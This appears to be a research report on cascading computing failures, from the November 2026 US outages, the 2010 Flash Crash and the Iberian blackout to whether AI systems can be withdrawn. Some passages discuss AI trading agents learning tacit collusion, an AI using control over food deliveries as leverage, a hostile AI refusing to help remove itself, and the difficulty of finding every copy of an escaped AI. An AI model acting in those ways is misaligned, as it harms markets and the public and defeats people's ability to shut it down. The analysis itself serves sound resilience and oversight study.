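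The trouble started at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to the FAA timeline in Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). It was the longest nationwide halt to departures since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, but said some had other causes. Burke gives a total of nearly 10,000 cancellations for the halt and its aftermath. Airlines cancelled more than 2,500 flights on the Saturday, according to ABC News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026), and were still recovering on the Sunday. Including delays, the failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

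Kristjan Port, the Estonian commentator whose article Daily Baltic summarises, notes that officials, not the router itself, stopped the flights because they could no longer rely on their radar and radios. Port takes this as a sign that organisations are losing the ability to keep going when something breaks. Stopping was a sensible fallback here, though he may be right about many organisations. More than 3,000 flights landed safely that day, and grounding the rest did far less harm than a collision would have.

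### Whether the November outages had a common cause

Government officials and the companies said they had found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Someone broke into an unclassified CIA system around the same time, but nobody has linked the break-in to the outages. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said that a new AI system for predicting air traffic problems had nothing to do with the grounding.

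Seven failures in a week can happen by chance. If the United States averages three newsworthy outages a week and they occur at random, about one week in 30 will have seven or more. If the average is only one, about one week in 12,000 will. The average is hard to estimate because it depends on what reporters consider worth covering. After the flights stopped, a hotel chain's sign-in problem became national news, though it might have gone unnoticed a month earlier. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes John Herrman of New York magazine, who said the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence".

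AI may still have contributed indirectly, by finding security flaws faster than people can safely repair them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Each fix can break something, but testing them all takes time, during which attackers could exploit the flaws. The evidence for this link is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said publicly that some systems there had failed to restart after urgent repairs to PHP, a programming language used by many websites.

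The evidence that AI was involved in the banks' failures comes from three unnamed people who described private conversations with members of Congress. There is no such evidence for the FAA, whose technicians were replacing a cable. Microsoft said that AI and AI agents did not cause its outage, but did not explain what its original network fix was for. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) nonetheless describes all of these failures as the first real wave of AI's unintended consequences, though its own list of causes includes the FAA's ageing copper wires, which would have needed replacing with or without AI.

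Rushed software fixes could make separate organisations fail together even if they have no supplier in common. When AI finds a serious flaw in a language such as PHP, thousands of organisations have to change their systems in the same few days. Releasing the fix in stages, as CrowdStrike now does with its rules, would limit the damage if the fix is faulty. But it would also leave the machines that get the fix last exposed for longer, and Google has warned that hackers use AI to work out flaws from published fixes. People therefore have to weigh the risk that a faulty fix causes a common-mode failure against the risk that an attack does.

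### Panic buying

The outages hardly affected food supplies, but shoppers prepared for shortages anyway. Walmart said customers were buying propane, bottled water and camping gear (Mion, 2026, *Walmart shoppers stocked up on emergency supplies after series of tech outages*). CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters* describes a surge in sales of generators and tinned food at Walmart and Costco. The outages may not explain all of this buying, since Lichtenberg (2026), in *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October*, found that Costco members had started stocking up weeks earlier.

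Shoppers who act on the same fear can empty a shop even if its computers are working. If customers at the shop in the earlier ordering example suddenly wanted three times as much as usual, its 1.2 days of stock would last less than ten hours. Households that bought supplies gradually before any outage would need less from the shop in a crisis.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs can fail together without sharing a supplier or a fault, because each one reacts to prices that the others help set. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6,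 2010* (2010).

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund was selling them to protect itself against falling share prices.

The fund set the program to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. This works well if heavy trading means that many people want to buy. That afternoon, heavy trading often meant that high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts among themselves. These firms hold each position only briefly and try to end the day with none. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then push the number to 100,000 by reselling to one another,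 the program sells 9,000, even though no new investor has arrived to keep them.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell heavily, and the E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls by another 1.7% |
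| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer stops E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their normal prices |

The fund finished selling in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which combined several methods with human judgement, had taken it more than five hours. But speed was only part of the problem. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 while prices were rising, when there were enough buyers to absorb them.

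Before the pause, offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, while the program still had over $2 billion to sell. In the share market, many firms' trading systems stopped automatically because prices had moved too far. Staff then had to decide whether the prices were real, and some firms stayed out. That was prudent for each firm, but it left sellers with hardly anyone to trade with. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from their earlier level.

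*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined records of individual E-mini trades from the day of the crash and the three days before. It found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. They usually bought a little and sold it soon afterwards, which was harmless on an ordinary day but gave little support to a market facing one very large seller. Testing any one of their trading programs alone might therefore have revealed nothing wrong.

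The two regulators' report did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel. American authorities said these orders added to the imbalance that day. The size of their effect is still disputed, but either way, heavy selling met a shortage of buyers.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A failure at Knight Capital, an American broker, on 1 August 2012 stayed mostly within the firm. When Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to exchanges, a technician missed one. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, that function could no longer count the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after it should have stopped.

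In about 45 minutes, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 small customer orders. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of nearly $7 billion and lost more than $460 million getting out of them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then ran the old function too, which made the problem worse.

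Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. A limit on the firm's total position would have worked better. At the average rate the position grew, a $100 million limit would have stopped the trading in less than a minute.

Other investors had to rescue Knight within days, though the wider market kept operating. Much of the money Knight lost went to the people on the other side of its trades. But when a flight is cancelled or a load of food spoils, nobody gains what the passenger or the grocer loses.

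### How trading halts break the loop

The five-second pause in 2010 helped because it stopped programs from reacting to each other's trades. People and slower programs had time to see that contracts were cheap and place buy orders, so sellers had buyers when trading resumed. Nobody had to repair a program or understand what had gone wrong.

American regulators have since built this into the rules for individual shares. If a share's price reaches a limit above or below its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. Trading across the whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next trading day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic. It was not meant to prevent further falls, and it did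 not, because investors had good reasons to think companies were worth less.

Halts can also do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Once prices neared the first limit, investors hurried to sell before they lost the chance. The market closed early twice in four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the government suspended the rule. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges had nearly 1,300 trading halts. Many were in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders found it hard to price a fund when they could not trade it or some of the shares it held.

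A price limit would also do little to stop a fault like Knight's, since most of the 154 stocks moved by less than 10%. Brokers need their own limits to stop such faults, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million partly because it lacked adequate ones.

### AI systems that trade alike

The programs of 2010 followed rules that people had written. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models or data to decide what to buy and sell could take similar positions, and then all sell when the market came under stress. It also said that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely, without anyone intending it. The committee did not claim that AI had already caused a crash.

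A small calculation shows why similarity matters. Suppose that for every 1% fall in price, the programs that react to falls sell enough to push the price down by another k%. Those sales cause more sales, and the total is:

total fall = first fall / (1 − k)

A fall of 1% becomes 1.4% if k is 0.3, 2% if k is 0.5, and 5% if k is 0.8. If k reaches 1, the selling never dies out on its own. Firms that adopt the same model raise k even if the model makes good decisions for each of them. A trading halt sets k to zero for a few minutes, and buyers who use different methods lower it permanently. The calculation treats k as fixed, but in a real crash it would probably rise as buyers withdrew.

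AI traders might also act alike by limiting how much they trade. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested this in a simulated market where each of several AI traders had private information about what an asset was worth. A trader who buys heavily pushes the price towards the true value, which leaves less profit for everyone. The traders earn more as a group if they all limit their trading, but each could earn more for itself by buying a little more than the rest.

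The AI traders learned by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of how much each action earned in each situation. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing with each other. Dou and colleagues found two ways this could happen.

In the first case, the traders learned to treat an unusual price as a sign that someone was trading too heavily, and responded by trading heavily themselves for a while. The prospect of this response made it unprofitable to trade more heavily than the others. This worked only when prices had little random movement, because otherwise an unusual price was not a reliable sign. In the second case, the traders held back without any such strategy. When a trader bought heavily and lost money through bad luck, it lowered its estimate of how profitable heavy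 buying was and might never try it again. Traders that learned by the same method shared this bias, so all of them became too cautious. Dou and colleagues call the first case artificial intelligence and the second artificial stupidity.

The experiment gives some reason to doubt that rival AI systems would keep one another in check, because the competing traders ended up acting together against the interests of everyone else in the market. Competition law would have trouble with such a case, since it usually looks for an agreement and there was none. But these traders were simple learning programs that had practiced extensively in a stable, artificial market. Real traders enter and leave, change their methods and face human competitors, and any of these might disrupt the pattern. The experiment also tested trading for profit, which is very different from AI systems withholding a service to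 gain power.

### Why deliveries cannot pause for long

Share markets close every night and every weekend, and most people barely notice. After the attacks of September 2001, American stock exchanges stayed shut until the following Monday. Investors who needed cash had a difficult few days, but shares do not spoil during a delay. When trading resumes, an exchange can work through the backlog of orders in seconds.

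Transport does have a backlog, and clearing it can take much longer than the pause itself. If a service normally uses a share u of its capacity, then:

time to clear the backlog = length of pause × u / (1 − u)

An airline system that normally runs at 90% of capacity would need 45 hours to catch up after being grounded for five hours. This is close to what happened in November 2026, when a halt of less than five hours led to three days of disruption. A food depot running at 80% of capacity would need four days to clear the backlog from a one-day stoppage, and one running at 95% would need 19 days. The real delay would be shorter, because shops would not want all of the missed deliveries. Some lost sales, such as lunches, are not made up the next day. Even so, a depot that has cut its spare capacity to save money will recover more slowly from any pause.

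A 15-minute halt in deliveries would not affect the shop with 1.2 days of yoghurt, and a five-hour halt would barely affect it. A three-day halt would leave its shelf empty for most of that time. An AI system that threatened to stop trading shares would have little leverage, since exchanges can close on purpose and reopen without it. An AI system that scheduled food deliveries would have more, because people would need to replace its work within a day or two.

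Some parts of the chain can hardly pause. Officials could ground aircraft in November, but they still had to guide down those already in the air. Refrigerated food is almost as urgent. VandeHei and Allen report that hackers have been breaking into supermarket refrigerators across Europe and spoiling food, with losses in the millions of dollars.

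## What a long, society-wide loss of computing could do

A three-day halt in deliveries would empty many shelves, but few people would go hungry, because most homes contain some food. A nationwide loss of computing lasting weeks or months could be much more dangerous. The danger would depend on what else failed. Business computers might stop while telephones and electricity still worked, or telephones and the internet might fail too. The power grid might also fail, which would stop computers and telephones once their batteries and generators ran out.

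The table gives rough estimates of when many people would first be in serious trouble, assuming that the loss is nationwide and no help comes from abroad:

| Need | Computing alone | Communications too | Power too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Weeks, if staff can't move enough by hand | One to two weeks | About a week |
| Water | Probably never, if staff can work the pumps by hand | Weeks, if repairs and chemicals arrive late | Hours to days, as backup fuel runs out |
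| Medicine | A month or more, as stocks run down | The first day, for people who can't call an ambulance | Hours, for people on electrical equipment at home |
| Fuel | Days to weeks | Days to weeks | The first day, at stations without generators |
| Pay | The first payday | The first day, for people without cash | The first day, for people without cash |

No modern society has lost all three for months without outside help, so figures for the later stages come from models.

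### Computers fail but phones and power work

On the first day, shops could sell their stock for cash, and lorries already loaded could leave. Chilled food would run short within a day or two. Shop staff would then have to phone in orders, or depots could send every shop the same load.

How long people could eat would depend on how much food staff could move this way. Suppose households have enough food for s days, deliveries continue at a share d of the normal amount, and people eat a share n of what they normally eat:

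days until the food runs out = s / (n − d)

With a week's food at home, the results are:

| Deliveries, compared with normal | If people eat normally | If people eat a quarter less |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | 9 days |
| 50% | 14 days | 28 days |
| 70% | 23 days | 140 days |
| 80% | 35 days | The food does not run out |

If food distributors could keep moving 80% of their normal volume, as Maersk's chairman said his company did, a country could probably avoid hunger by eating less. But Maersk had help from outside specialists, who would be scarce if every company needed them. The averages also don't show that some families have only two days' food and no money to buy more.

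Doubling the food at home doubles every figure in the table. The British government advises households to keep some tinned food and bottled water for emergencies. Commercial stocks are harder to judge. Britain also imports much of its food, so it would need working ports as well as depots.

Medicine supply would probably be a bigger problem after a month than in the first week. A pharmacist without records can read the drug and dose on a patient's empty box, but making more of the drug is harder. A drug factory needs exact ingredients in the right order and a record of every batch. That makes it more like Jaguar Land Rover's assembly lines, which made nothing for five weeks after a cyberattack, than like Maersk's docks.

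Paying wages would become urgent at the end of the month. Banks with a usable copy of their records could repeat the previous month's wage payments. If they had no such copy, the government might have to hand out cash. Giving £100 a week to 55 million adults would take £5.5 billion in notes each week, though shops would return many of them to circulation.

The insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge modelled a cyberattack on a major payment system (Lloyd's, 2023). They estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, with a range from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the most extreme. They put the chance of the mildest version at 3.3% in five years and of the most extreme at 0.12%. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so the central estimate is less than 1% of output over the five years. But the estimate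 measures lost output, so it barely reflects the harm to a family that can't buy food for two weeks.

Within a year, most firms would probably have rebuilt their basic systems. The country would be poorer and some patients would have died for lack of medicine, but mass starvation seems unlikely as long as people can still make phone calls and run machines.

### Losing communications as well

Without telephones, a depot manager can't find out which shops have run out of bread or whether a bridge is closed. Drivers could carry written orders back to the depot, so each shop's request would arrive a day late. That delay is tolerable for an order of flour but not for a hospital's order of blood. Deliberate national internet shutdowns are only partial evidence of what this kind of loss would do, because they leave the power on.

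People would also lose access to money they still had. A bank may have complete records and its own generator, but a shop can't check a customer's balance if its connection to the bank is down. Some cards work offline, because the chip lets the terminal check that the card is genuine and the PIN is correct. The bank must allow this in advance, up to a set limit, and it takes the risk that the customer's account can't cover the purchase. It might accept that risk for an afternoon, but probably not for a month.

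### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The power outage that hit mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 was a short version of the worst kind of computing loss. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the failure spread in about 90 seconds and that operators took 12 hours to restore power in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member panel, which blamed the accident on many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. Perrow's theory predicts this sort of accident.

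Mobile service in Portugal failed gradually during the Iberian blackout. Portuguese base stations have batteries that last two to eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, and only the most important stations have generators, so most batteries ran out before the power came back. *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, found that the share of Portuguese users with no service rose from under 0.1% to over 10% within two hours. By late evening it was more than a third, and over 60% in the worst-affected areas.

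During Portugal's blackout, emergency calls were very difficult to make on fixed lines but still worked wherever at least one mobile network did, the Portuguese regulator said in Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025). Lusa's *Working group calls for 72-hour energy autonomy after a blackout* (2026) reports that a Portuguese parliamentary group has since recommended at least 72 hours of backup energy for critical infrastructure. That is six times as long as the blackout lasted, but it would cover only the first three days of a long one.

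Cremades, Esandi and Pérez (2025), in *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain's Payment Systems*, found that the system that settles transfers between banks kept running, with some delays, but customers had trouble reaching it. Between noon and midnight that day, Spaniards spent €340 million by card, 55% less than on a comparable Monday three weeks earlier. Card spending fell 35% at large retailers and food businesses, 46% at petrol stations and 62% at restaurants.

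At the worst moments, small shops made over 80% fewer card sales than usual, while large shops did much better and sometimes served the small shops' customers. Large shops were more likely to have generators and terminals that could take cards offline. Small shops closed because they had no working lights, scales or tills. Card terminals were rarely the problem, since their batteries last about 24 hours in normal use.

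When the power failed in Spain, cash helped people who already had some. Fewer than 4% of Spanish cash machines had backup power. Banco de España's *How do we pay when the power goes out?* reports that the machines that still worked ran out of notes, while others shut down with money inside. Banks restocked the machines over the next two days. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, says several authorities advise Europeans to keep some cash for emergencies.

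Spending recovered quickly. BBVA Research's *The blackout in real time* (2025) found that the bank's customers spent 14% more by card the next day than on an ordinary Tuesday in April 2024, and 37% more the day after that. People had postponed most of their shopping by a day or two, but they couldn't have postponed it for a month.

Even so, some people died. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* notes eight reported deaths, but estimates that 167 more people died in Spain over the following two days than expected for the time of year, with a 95% range of 28 to 300. That is an increase of roughly 7%, and women over 85 accounted for much of it. The study found no clear increase in Portugal, which also lost all its power. A death rate from one day can't be multiplied to predict deaths over a month, because some of the most vulnerable people die early, while hunger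 and dirty water take longer to kill.

### Weeks or months without power

Water would probably become the most urgent problem. Drinking water and sewage are moved by electric pumps, whose backup generators need diesel. Fuel depots need electricity to load the tankers that deliver the diesel, so each service would depend on the other. A government could break this dependence by sending generators to a few depots, if it knew which ones and could reach them.

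Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge (2015) described a scenario in which a cyberattack on part of the American grid leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC without power. Deaths rise as health and safety systems fail. Ports close, water supplies are disrupted and transport breaks down. Other states still have power, though, and could send food and engineers.

In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) tried to work out when such a power loss would cause famine. Their model links the electric grid, liquid fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce, so that a shortage in one can reduce the others. They checked it against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts and then applied it to the United States.

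If a cyberattack severely damaged the grid and recovery took a few weeks or months, Americans would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if people shared the food fairly. If recovery from a nuclear electromagnetic pulse over most of the country took a year, famine could follow. The Venezuelan blackouts were far shorter, so they test the model's predictions for the early weeks better than its predictions for later months.

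This result depends heavily on fair sharing. Suppose the food supply falls to 70% of normal and people can stay reasonably healthy on 65%. Equal shares would keep everyone alive. But if half the population kept eating normally, the other half would get only 40%, and many of them would starve even though the country had enough food for everyone.

### Harvests after a global loss of industry

After the first year, the main question would be how much food farmers could grow. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, modelled a global loss of electrical infrastructure. They studied maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together provide 57% of the calories people eat.

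The researchers compared present yields in small areas around the world with farmers' use of nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for differences in climate and soil. In simplified form, their model is:

ln(yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigation + b₄ × machinery + climate and soil

Because the model uses the logarithm of the yield, the effects of separate losses multiply. If losing irrigation cut a yield by 40% and losing machinery cut it by 20%, a farmer who lost both would have 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of the original yield.

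In the first year, farmers have no electric irrigation but can use stored supplies. The world's diesel stocks would run farm machinery for a little over a year if nobody else used them. Spare nitrogen fertiliser would cover only about 12% of normal use. From the second year, farmers have no fuel, manufactured fertiliser or pesticide. They rely on manure and working cattle, and people have slaughtered most other livestock.

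| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Crop yields fall furthest where farming is most industrialised. They drop by up to 75% in parts of Central Europe, compared with an average of about 26% in Africa.

Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger, partly because they had no suitable data on seeds. Many farmers buy new seed every year, and seed saved from modern maize hybrids may grow poorly. An earlier study, based on yields before industrial farming, estimated a 60% fall. The model also gives some odd results, such as higher rice yields without pesticides. It is better for showing which regions are vulnerable than for predicting a particular country's harvest.

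If the harvest fell by half, the food supply could fall by less, because people could eat grain that would otherwise feed animals. Suppose a region grows 100 units of grain. People eat 55 and feed 45 to animals, which provide 5 units of meat and milk, so people get 60 in all. If the harvest falls by 45% and people eat all of it, they still get 55. A country that already ate most of its grain directly would gain much less from this.

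Researchers connected with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that plans for food supply in catastrophes, are more hopeful about what people could do with preparation. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) concluded that methods that don't need industry could feed the world several times over. *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) found that nearly everyone could also have water, sanitation, shelter and basic medical care in the short and medium term. Several of the researchers behind the yield estimates also belong to ALLFED. Their estimates are compatible with these findings, because the estimates cover what farmers would lose, while the two papers cover what people could produce if they reorganised in time.

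Stored food would give them some of that time. Moersdorf and colleagues cite an estimate that global reserves would last four to seven months. After a loss of power, though, much of the grain might sit in silos hundreds of miles from the people who needed it.

### The claim that 90% of Americans could die

American politicians and security experts have often said that an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) could kill nine in ten Americans by taking down the grid. An EMP of this kind is a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground, and it damages electronics over a wide area.

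The best-known source is a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 10 July 2008, published as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican congressman, had read an advance copy of *One Second After*, a novel in which a single weapon shuts down the country and 90% of the population is dead a year later. He asked whether this was realistic.

William Graham, chairman of the commission Congress set up to study EMP, answered that it was "in the correct range". He said that nobody had experienced such a loss in a country of 300 million people, most of whom did not provide their own food. He added that about 30 million people could probably survive in a basically rural economy, and that Americans had once lived that way.

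Later witnesses repeated the figure without mentioning the novel. Pry (2015), in *The EMP Threat*, told Congress that EMP could kill up to nine in ten Americans through starvation, disease and social collapse. According to Power Magazine, James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, told a Senate committee that there were essentially two estimates of the share of Americans who would die, two-thirds and 90%, and that the commission's 2008 report dealt with the matter briefly. Lowell Wood, a member of the commission, is quoted in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* as saying that the commission had estimated tens of millions of deaths, perhaps many more, but also that most Americans would die.

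Nobody has published a model that produces the 90% figure, and Graham's reasoning doesn't establish it. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but its land could have fed more. Wood compared life after an EMP to the 1880s, and the country had 50 million people in 1880. Starting from that population, Graham's method would imply that 17% of people would survive instead of 10%.

The figure could still be roughly right in a bad enough case. Americans in 1860 had horses, wells, hand tools and neighbours who knew how to farm, and most lived in the countryside. Most Americans now live in cities, which Graham agreed had about three days' food. If nobody could move grain or clean water, people would die long before poor harvests mattered.

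The claim also depends on physical damage. Bartlett assumed that the pulse would destroy large transformers, which would take about 18 months to replace. Graham contrasted this with the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, when protective equipment prevented damage and power returned within two days. A cyberattack that erased software but left transformers intact would be much closer to the 2003 case, though one that destroyed many transformers could be closer to Bartlett's scenario. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to the effects of losing computing alone.

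### Whether people could adapt in time

People can adapt partly by doing less. The British shops in the study by Rekik and colleagues each carried up to about 18,000 products. At ten seconds per product, writing out an order for all of them would take 50 hours, while an order for 200 basic foods would take about half an hour. A depot could also send each shop a standard load based on the number of people nearby, and a dispatcher could plan the delivery on a paper map.

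Local trade could make up some of the remaining shortfall. A dairy farmer whose usual buyer had stopped collecting could sell milk in the nearest town, though without cooling or pasteurisation it would spoil quickly and might make people ill. A large city could not feed itself this way, because the surrounding farms may grow mainly one or two crops.

Rationing would make supplies last longer and protect people with little cash, but officials would need to know who lived where. Britain registered its population on paper in September 1939, before food rationing began in January 1940. A government that had lost its computers would have to make new lists while people were already short of food. It could start by giving the same food parcel to everyone who came to a school or town hall, and accept that some people would collect two.

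Skills would be harder to replace than lists. In a week, a retired dispatcher could teach a few assistants to plan deliveries, but someone who has never run a water treatment works by hand could accidentally poison a town's water supply. A lack of skills would also slow a return to older farming methods. Moersdorf and colleagues suggest that small farms which still use traditional methods could teach other farmers, and that the best time would be the first year, while tractors still had fuel.

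## Whether a network or an AI system can be withdrawn once in use

People sometimes switch computing off on purpose. In 2026 Iran's government cut its citizens off from the global internet for 88 days, and the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI models. Both cases help show whether people could stop using an AI system that became dangerous.

Whether people can withdraw an AI system depends largely on how much else they would have to switch off with it. Replacing one model with another usually costs the least, and giving the work back to people costs more. Disconnecting a data centre also stops the other programs that run there, and shutting down a network affects nearly everyone.

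### Replacing one model with another

Switching cost is the money, time and lost output needed to replace one system with another. For AI models, much of this cost is testing. Suppose an agency uses one model in 40 programs. Connecting a program to a different model takes about an hour, but staff need two weeks per program to check that the new answers are good enough. Five teams would need 16 weeks to change all 40 programs. If they had already tested a second model in those programs, they could finish in a day.

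The US government's break with Anthropic is the largest recent case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion, Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

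On 27 February President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense One (2026) reported that agencies would have six months to phase them out, and that replacing them might take several months or longer. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered their removal "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, by 2 September.

In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her order struck down the wider measures, including a ban on military contractors doing unrelated business with the company. But it left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to Popular AI (2026) in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington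 ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its systems under a separate law on the security of government purchases. The exclusion therefore stood, but it is unclear how many Pentagon systems had stopped using Claude by December.

The Pentagon formally called Claude a significant supply chain risk but allowed up to 180 days to remove it. This resembles the firm that keeps a fraudulent ordering system running while it installs a replacement. Six months is reasonable in a dispute over contract terms, because the old model keeps working in the meantime, but it would be far too long if the model were doing serious harm.

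The government also wanted the supplier's help, and Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not cooperate during the phase-out. Laws or contracts can usually compel a company to help, but people could not rely on a hostile AI system to help remove itself.

### Giving the work back to people

If no other model is safe to use, people have to do the work themselves. They may have become worse at it, even if they never left the job.

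Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four medical centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool. The tool marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. Doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

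Before they had the AI tool, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. After the tool was introduced, the rate when they worked without AI fell to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 such examinations.

The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a change in the patients might explain part of the fall. If the tool caused the fall, plans that rely on occasional practice to maintain skills may not work, because these doctors had still worked without AI some of the time.

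Some skills seem to last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and handle the aircraft, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. A dispatcher who returned to manual work might likewise remember how to book a lorry but struggle to decide which of 50 late deliveries should go first.

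A modest loss of skill can be expensive. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. If a firm's staff could do 80% of the ordering by hand and lost the same share of that ability, they could do about 63%. The cost of the five-week stoppage in the earlier example would then rise from £50 million to about £92 million. Finding growths is very different from ordering food, so the calculation shows only how sensitive the cost is to skill. Neither study covers workers who have been away from a job for years, or a firm that has dismissed them.

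### Disconnecting a data centre

Engineers can withdraw a model without its users' cooperation by disconnecting the building where it runs. Unplugging only the network cables leaves the model running but unable to reach anything outside, while cutting the power and stopping the backup generators shuts it down.

The cost of disconnecting the building depends on who else uses it. If 500 firms rent computers there and each would lose £200,000 for every day offline, disconnecting it would cost them £100 million a day. If 450 of them could move their work to a second site within hours, the cost would fall to £10 million a day.

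Some data centres are much harder to do without. By one estimate, 50% to 70% of internet traffic in 2016 passed through a group of data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. Disconnecting all of them would come close to shutting down a network.

A company knows where its own AI product runs, but it might not know where the copies of an escaped system are. Suppose an escaped system has copies in 20 data centres, and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each copy. They would have only about a 36% chance of finding all 20. Even with a 99% chance of finding each copy, they would miss at least one about 18% of the time, and a remaining copy could spread again.

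### Iran's two shutdowns

In 1931 the US government would not switch off the electricity for two minutes to honour Edison. Iran's government accepted a much longer interruption of internet service when it faced mass protests and then a war.

Iran shut down the internet twice in 2026. *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (Filterwatch, 2026) describes the first shutdown, and *Wartime Digital Isolation* (Filterwatch, 2026) covers the first week of the second. Filterwatch is an Iranian digital rights group that opposes such shutdowns, but its account relies largely on traffic measurements by outside organisations.

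| | First shutdown | Second shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 8 January to about 27 January | 28 February to 26 May |
| Occasion | Nationwide protests | American and Israeli air strikes |
| Domestic network | Down until about 17 January | Running from the start, with serious faults in March |
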